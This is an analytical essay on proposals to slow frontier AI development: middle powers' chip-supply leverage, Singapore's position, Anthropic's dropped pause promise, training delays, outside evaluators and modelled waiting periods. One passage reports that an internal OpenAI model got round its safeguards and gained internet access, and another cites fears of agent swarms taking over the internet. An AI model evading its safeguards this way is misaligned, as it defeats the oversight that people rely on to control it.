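The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is one encouraging precedent. After the second crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft first, Singapore and the European Union followed within a day or so, and the United States held out until 13 March. Singapore could close its airspace to the plane even though it makes no airliners. Tharman made a similar point about AI, saying that vulnerable countries are sometimes first to want guardrails and "the major powers eventually come on board". But 346 people had died in the two crashes before the groundings. Countries also had leverage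 because an aircraft has to land somewhere to earn money, whereas a model that does research inside a Californian company doesn't need access to any other country's market.

### Using the chip supply chain

Dutch, Japanese and Korean companies make products that no AI developer can do without for long. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines. Japanese companies supply much of the world's silicon wafers and the light-sensitive chemicals that coat them. Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan, home of TSMC, has an even stronger position, but relies on the United States for defence against China.

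Cutting off memory would have the quickest effect. Suppose a company expects to quadruple its compute every year, which is about how fast Anthropic's spending on compute was growing, and a Korean embargo stops that growth. After a year the company would have a quarter of the compute it had planned for. By the formula Tadepalli used, its research would then run at 54% of the expected pace. Because the shortfall builds up gradually, the company would lose about three months of progress in the first year and seven in the second.

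That is close to the extra year Amodei asked for in September, and no other measure available to middle powers would gain nearly as much time. The estimate is rough. A company could reduce the effect by moving chips from customers to research, and Micron, the American memory maker, would expand as fast as it could.

But a Korean embargo would fall almost entirely on American companies. American rules have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, so Chinese chip makers already get little of it directly. To slow China too, the Netherlands and Japan would have to stop supplying its factories with spare parts, maintenance and chemicals. Even then, the factories could run for some time on their existing stocks. The three governments would need to act together and estimate the effects on both superpowers accurately enough that neither gained much on the other.

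The middle powers have never tried anything like this. The Netherlands has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it and Japan restricted more chipmaking equipment, both times at Washington's request. Using export controls against the United States would be harder. ASML makes a vital part of its machines, the light source, in San Diego, and Washington claims the right to control foreign products made with American technology. South Korea also hosts about 28,500 American troops.

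An embargo also becomes less effective with use. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. Korean manufacturers kept working, found other suppliers and began to make more of the chemicals at home. Washington and Beijing would respond to an embargo in the same way, with far more money.

Suppliers could keep selling but attach a condition. South Korea, for example, might supply memory only for AI chips that go to registered data centres open to inspection. This would be far less provocative than an embargo and would not have to wait for a treaty between the United States and China. It would not slow anyone down at first, but it would begin the record of chips that inspectors would need for a limit on training. China could still make unregistered chips with its own memory.

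### What Singapore wants

Singapore is a good test of the idea because it is well suited to hosting and testing but has little of the power that comes with a big market or a chip monopoly. Its best-known contribution is the Singapore Consensus, which came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including people from American AI companies and Chinese universities. The Singapore Consensus divides safety research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems people can trust, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment.

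The Consensus shows that Singapore can get Americans and Chinese to agree on a text about AI safety. This agreement was fairly easy to reach, though, because the text lists research that would help everyone and does not limit what anyone may build. It would help a slowdown mainly indirectly, by giving researchers a shared list of things to do with the extra time. Amodei objected to the 2023 proposals because nobody had such a list.

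Singapore's ministers use comparisons with aviation to explain their interest in AI safety. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said in New Delhi that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus but could not run a major airport without caring how aircraft are built, repaired and guided. She also warned that badly targeted rules can hold back innovation and give citizens a false promise of protection, because "we still do want to benefit from this technology" (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). Teo wants AI to be safe so that people can benefit from it, much as an airport operator wants safe aircraft so that more people will fly.

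Singapore's government has a lot at stake, as more than 70 leading companies have set up AI centres in the country, according to its *NAIS update*, a review of its national AI strategy. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), Teo told researchers that Singapore could not outspend the biggest investors and would compete by offering "an environment of trust". She has also been sceptical of using regulation to slow AI's advance. Tharman described AI as a "plus" for productivity and said the challenge was to spread the gains across the workforce.

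Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said at the United Nations on 26 September that "it is too late to call for a halt", citing the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He proposed a UN framework convention on AI, like the one on climate change, and an international body to set technical standards. He compared safeguards to the brakes that let a driver go fast. "Rules do not stop us or slow us down," he said, and he thought they would give countries the confidence to move faster.

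That is close to the opposite of what Richardson and Plueckebaum want their government to help with. Singapore could still host talks, since Trump and Xi might see a country campaigning for a slowdown as less neutral. But hosts do not usually create the demand for talks, and Balakrishnan was not trying to.

The same week, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that calls for binding international government oversight of frontier models. Such oversight would go well beyond voluntary testing, and governments could use it to limit how fast companies develop the models, even if Singapore has no such plan.

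Some academics in Singapore are more open to slowing down. Cher (2026) reported in *As AI firms call for accountability and limits, an opportunity beckons* that Bo An of Nanyang Technological University supports a slowdown in areas where people are losing the ability to control AI. He thinks developers should pause an activity if they can't contain the system or explain how they manage its serious risks, while low-risk work continues. Anthony Tung of the National University of Singapore pointed out that nobody has specified when a laboratory should stop or what evidence would let it start again. Experts from a middle power could draft those conditions without anyone's permission, even if their country had no frontier AI company or market of 450 million people.

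### Whether countries without frontier models can set limits

Most middle powers have no company at the frontier. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but neither leads the field, so no middle power has much to offer in exchange for American or Chinese restraint. Teo admitted that small states cannot dictate the rules for systems developed elsewhere. Singapore Law Watch's *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break*, an opinion piece from June 2026, called a coordinated slowdown "impossible" amid cut-throat commercial and geopolitical rivalry. It predicted that the stock market debuts of the big AI companies would make the competition worse.

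The usual reply is that countries can regulate what they don't make, as they do with aircraft. Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall go further in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), arguing that AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states and calling for an international agency for it. They are right that everyone has an interest in the outcome, but that interest doesn't give a government any control over it. The only states with real control are the few that supply the chip industry, and they would have to risk some of their own prosperity to use that control.

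Dependence on the United States increases that risk. The Business Times' *AI has granted America vast new power* (2026) describes Washington as the gatekeeper to frontier models and most compute. The American government froze some of Anthropic's releases overnight, and it could also cut off customers in a country that annoyed it. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

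Capri accepts the problem but still tells middle powers to work with the American companies that run much of their infrastructure. Teo rejects keeping all AI within national borders as a solution, because she thinks it is unachievable and would cut countries off from the best systems. She endorsed Bengio's hope that every country could be "at the table, not on the menu". A country can buy its models abroad and still have a say in the rules, and according to Asia Times, Singapore already makes a business of supplying trusted rules while others supply the models. But a supplier can accept a customer's views on labelling and testing much more easily than a limit on its own research.

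China can apply pressure too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in the Netherlands. Beijing blocked exports of the company's chips from China, European car makers began to run short, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. China needed only weeks to get this result, and the chips involved were cheap and simple. Singapore is also under pressure from the United States, through the Megaspeed investigation and November's licensing rule.

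Acting together would give countries some protection, because punishing more than 20 countries and the European Union at once would hurt either superpower. That is a good reason to work through declarations like the Finnish and Norwegian one. But the few states with the strongest leverage would face most of the retaliation, while every other country would benefit. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would want firm promises of help from the rest before accepting that risk.

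Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, an American company that sells data software to armies and intelligence agencies, rejects the middle-power approach. In Capri's account, Karp thinks AI safety simply means that America and its allies win the innovation race. Capri replies that Palantir's business is built to exploit the rivalry between the United States and China. That is a reason to examine Karp's view carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Many middle powers are American allies, and if they fear Chinese dominance most, they should help the United States stay ahead. Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chipmaking equipment already do that.

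The better reply to Karp is that an American victory would protect the allies only if the Americans could control the AI they had built. Amodei and Hassabis, who are building it, both said at Davos that racing makes control harder. A loss of control in California would endanger the Netherlands or Singapore as much as one in Beijing, and people in those countries would have had no vote on the risk. They therefore have a strong reason to want both the United States and China to slow down, even if they would much rather the United States finished first.

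## What the two men and their companies did next

Hassabis and Amodei gave nothing up when they said at Davos that they would like AI development to go more slowly. Economists call this "cheap talk", meaning statements that require no sacrifice, bind the speaker to nothing and can't be checked. Such statements may be sincere, but a company that secretly planned to race would have just as much reason to make them. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a developer is better off if its rival slows down, whether it plans to slow down itself or to race. The economist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about games like the assurance game, where talking might seem most likely to help.

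A company's actions are better evidence of its sincerity if they require a larger sacrifice than an insincere company would make. Suppose a reputation for responsibility is worth $100 million to an AI company because it attracts customers, recruits and friendly politicians. The company would spend $20 million on safety for that reason alone, so the spending reveals little about its motives. If it gave up $1 billion, it would probably have some other reason. A developer can give up money or time, make promises that are hard to take back, or support laws that would restrain both it and its rivals. But it sacrifices little by supporting a law that has no chance of passing or is going to pass anyway.

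In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, a documentary maker, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to press Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other big AI companies agreed to do the same. Hassabis did not say so then. His "I think so" in the interview with Emily Chang four months later was close to that in substance, but it was his own opinion and did not commit Google to anything.

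### The complaint that Amodei asked for too little

Days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* that Amodei's proposed policies "read like they were written for a different world". Amodei had warned that AI systems could escape control, and he thought powerful AI might be one or two years away. Yet he wanted governments to start with transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Binding rules could follow once those laws had produced evidence that such rules were needed.

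Hashim objected that a plan that needs a mild federal law first and a strict one afterwards is very unlikely to finish in two years. California took until almost three years after ChatGPT came out to pass SB 53, so even a mild law in one state took longer than the whole period Amodei forecast.

Amodei defended the gradual approach by arguing that lawmakers who know little about a technology may write detailed rules that achieve nothing, and that bad laws are hard to repeal. Hashim agreed that this was sensible in general, but he thought Amodei kept switching between calling the approach wise and calling it the most that politics would allow. Hashim argued that if politics was the obstacle, Anthropic could have pushed harder, and he accused it of watering down earlier bills. In 2024 the company lobbied to narrow SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor later vetoed.

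Hashim was right about the mismatch, although it doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere. A person can believe in a danger and still misjudge how quickly politicians will respond to it. Amodei's requests became much stronger during the year, which is some evidence for this more charitable reading.

### The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's next important step was away from a slowdown. Since 2023 the company had followed a Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that the promise covered both development and deployment. The promise did not depend on what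 anyone else did, so it committed Anthropic to slowing down unilaterally in that case.

On 24 February 2026, five weeks after Davos, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version that left out this promise. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider it did so because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That commitment would not require a delay if they believed Anthropic was behind, however great the risk.

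Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The change did at least make the policy consistent with Amodei's refusal on stage to slow down alone. It also gave outsiders more to check, because the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and for outside experts to review them.

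Still, this is the clearest evidence against Anthropic from the year. The old promise would have hurt the company most in the situation it was written for, a close race with inadequate safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew it as the race got closer. The episode also shows that a policy does little to bind a company that can rewrite it. Anthropic had revised the new version four more times by 8 July.

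### From an option to a request

On 4 June Anthropic published a post by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark on how much of the company's development work AI was doing. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into the company's products and systems, and engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Favaro and Clark warned that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, another term for closing the loop.

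Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Anthropic's post as saying that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier. That is weaker than "urging an industrywide pause", as Fortune described the post, because Anthropic could want the option without wanting to use it. In the extract reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement* (2026), Anthropic also said that its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would help build the systems that a credible slowdown or pause would need.

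A commentary published by the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the warning but argued that Anthropic had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, pointed out in its *Statement* (2026) that nobody had heeded its call for a pause. By then Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

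By September Amodei was asking outright for a slowdown. He wrote that he had changed his mind because of the acceleration since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's part in building its successors, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

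He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with proper attention to verification.

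Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed the call. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) introduced the leaders' statements as "new commitments", which overstated them. Amodei committed Anthropic to take only the first step alone, and that step does not slow AI development by itself.

Anthropic did carry it out. By the end of November it had brought in METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, along with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR's researchers looked at internal data and interviewed staff. Awkwardly for a company calling for a slowdown, they published a finding that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

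That finding counts against Anthropic because it means the company was still speeding up ten months after Davos and some weeks after Amodei's call to slow down. But outsiders know this because Anthropic, to its credit, let METR in and allowed it to publish, which a company interested only in its image would have avoided.

### The law Amodei proposed in November

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which outlined a federal law. The law would require a company to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. It would also require the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had already accepted, and let the government block a release, training run or internal use that put the public at unacceptable risk.

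Under the fourth element, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. An agency could lengthen the wait.

Amodei described two methods for the last element, slowing the frontier as a whole. The government could cap the compute that companies use for AI research, or it could stop them from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until safety had improved to match. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that he was open to both but more "enthusiastic" about the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

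Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project prefer the cap. They disagree with Amodei about whether anyone can tell that a model is safe enough. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that any decision to block a model would rest on contested judgment. An official can measure compute without having to decide whether a model is safe enough. But a cap treats careful and careless companies alike, so it gives neither a reason to improve. If safety tests were reliable, Amodei's method would clearly be better. At present, a company under commercial pressure would have many chances to argue that its model had passed.

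This plan addresses much of Hashim's January complaint, since it contains binding rules and lets the government stop a training run. But it came ten months after his article. Amodei had forecast one to two years, so at least two-fifths of the available time had gone, and possibly five-sixths, and Congress had not yet begun to write the law.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei also announced that Anthropic, without waiting for a law, had delayed training its next generation of models. It had decided that they needed better security and alignment than it could then provide. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would be longer if he was not satisfied by January.

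News reports differed on what Anthropic had paused. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, focused on the training delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in releases. CyberScoop conflated the two, though they were separate decisions. Besides delaying training, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, with no fixed end date, until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Before the release pause, it had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

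Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for capabilities research. The shortest wait Amodei wanted the law to require was more than four times as long.

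Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. But he added in a footnote that smaller-scale research was continuing and would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

The AI Futures Project estimated how long the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. It used a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of the work, and compared when AI would reach those capabilities with and without the delay. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median postponement was only two to three days, although Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

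So only about one-seventeenth of the six weeks is a real delay. Lifland's reason is that the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its researchers can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have and use those methods in January's training run. Other companies also keep working.

The 14-day wait does more, at least in the same model:

| Measure | Fully automated AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
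|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months later | about 3½ to 5 months later |

These figures assume that the wait applies to every new model from now until AI reaches the level in question. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumed, generously, that it begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. It found a delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day one. Because these results come from the same model, they don't independently confirm Lifland's.

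A 60-day wait causes a 126-day delay because every generation of models has to wait, and the delays add up. They add up slowly because researchers keep working with the previous model during each wait, and that model is only a little worse. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a company would have to hold each model back for nearly six months to gain the year that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

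The training delay therefore did very little to slow AI down. It could still be evidence of Amodei's sincerity if it cost Anthropic enough, since a company can lose sales by releasing a model late even if the world gains only three days. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November in the largest share sale on record, raising $81 billion, and ABC News reported that its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Investors didn't seem to mind the company's caution, although one day's trading can have many causes.

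StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader asked whether the delay was real or just "safety-washing". The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside Anthropic would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could settle the question by reporting what the company had planned to do with its computers in November and what it did with them instead.

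A third reader, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to go further. If a hurried project has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic gets there first and 60% when anyone else does, Anthropic would make the world less safe by dropping out. This example puts numbers on Amodei's case for staying in the race, which depends on the rest of the industry going equally fast without Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into racing to superintelligence as well as into better safety practices. If they would slow down without Anthropic, and this raised their chance of success from 60% to 80%, Anthropic would not improve the odds by staying in the race.

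OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained access to the internet, Lotz reported. Anthropic later accepted such a delay without having had an accident. On the day Amodei published his November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal for shared safety standards and for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

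### A pause if China joins

Amodei went a little further on 6 December, writing on X that the American AI industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought a global pause could give researchers at least another year or two to work on safety.

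A week earlier he had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements are consistent only if he meant a pause without China, because nobody tries to bring about something he considers undesirable. His December position, a conditional pause, is close to what Hassabis had accepted at Davos in January. He differs mainly in saying how unlikely he thinks such a pause is.

Amodei considered a global slowdown more realistic. In his account, democracies would restrain China through security measures and export controls, and China would also limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party. This last point is a large change from January, when he argued that authoritarian countries would keep going because AI was worth too much to them. That was one of his main reasons for thinking a slowdown impossible. If the party fears AI enough to hold it back, an agreement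 should be easier to reach than he had thought.

Lifland and his colleagues would reverse the order. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei estimates the American lead at up to six or twelve months, which would leave room for a short pause. The pause would also be more credible than a signal that required no sacrifice, which Beijing would have good reason to ignore. But the Chinese government might use the time to catch up, and the United States would find that out only after losing part of its lead.

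### Google DeepMind's record

In January, Hassabis sounded more willing to stop than Amodei did, but Google DeepMind has since done less than Anthropic to slow itself down. There is no public sign that Google DeepMind has postponed a training run for safety reasons, adopted a waiting period, or given outside evaluators the access that Anthropic has given them.

Google released Project Genie within about ten days of the Davos session, according to Transformer. It is a world model that lets users create and move around in virtual environments. Hassabis had named world models on stage as one of the things to watch on the way to AGI. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, promoting it for work by AI agents, and other models followed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in February that it expected to make $175 billion to $185 billion of capital investments in 2026, mostly in servers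 and data centres. That was about twice what it had spent in 2025.

None of this breaks a promise, because Hassabis never said he would slow down alone. Google DeepMind also had no promise like Anthropic's to abandon. In February 2025 it wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic took much the same position a year later and drew far more criticism, because it had once promised more.

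Hassabis mostly contributed ideas and support. He proposed his American testing body in July and endorsed Amodei's call in September. His chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, signed the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has since reached 1,386 signatures. The testing body is the most substantial of these, since it would eventually bind Google too. But a 30-day review before release would be a small burden for Google, and it is easier for an established company than for a new one.

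Google's political spending is harder to interpret. Transformer reported that in January Google and Meta launched California Leads, a political fund with $10 million to support "pragmatic" candidates for the state legislature. California passed SB 53 and may well pass stricter AI laws. The word "pragmatic" could mean almost anything, and Hassabis does not run Google's lobbying. But if the fund worked to defeat the legislators most likely to require a slowdown, that would cast doubt on Google's support for one.

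Hassabis also has less freedom than Amodei. He runs one part of a much larger public company and reports to its chief executive, so he presumably can't hold back a major product on his own. That may explain why Google did so little, but it is also a reason to expect less from his personal support for a pause. Google could afford a pause better than Anthropic could, since most of its revenue comes from advertising.

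### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's support for regulation has sceptics. In October 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture" strategy based on fear-mongering. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its biggest companies, shapes the rules for its own benefit. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that the company's calls for regulation had drawn this charge.

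The charge seems plausible. Risk assessments, licensed testing and embedded evaluators cost roughly the same for large and small companies. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its share sale, could easily afford them, but the expense might keep a new competitor out. A waiting period for everyone would also tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. Anthropic also benefits from its own warnings, because saying that its product may soon be able to improve itself tells investors how good the product is.

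Hashim also worried about Anthropic's owners. He thought selling shares to the public would weaken the company's governance just when governance mattered most. He noted that Amodei warned of takeovers by undemocratic countries with large data centres while accepting investment from them. In a 2025 message to staff, which WIRED published, Amodei had said it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success.

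Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has less choice than it seems. The timing of the November plan is an example of the last. CyberScoop pointed out that the plan came less than a month after an election marked by anger at the AI industry, and the Democrats' leader in the House had already called AI regulation a top priority. New rules were likely to come before Congress anyway, so Amodei had an obvious interest in helping to write them.

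The details of what Amodei asked for are the best reply to the charge. He wrote that a federal law should mostly be a minimum, with states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect AI companies from liability for the harm they cause. Companies that want regulation for their own protection usually want the opposite, a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protection from lawsuits if they obey it. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Amodei, strongly agreed with him on both points. Amodei's positions would expose Anthropic to laws from fifty state legislatures and an unknown number of lawsuits, a large risk to accept if the company only wanted to keep out competitors.

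His support for stricter chip controls is much weaker evidence. In the same essay he backed three bills to tighten them, including the AI Overwatch Act. He may be right to support them, but the bills would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and it is Nvidia that would lose sales.
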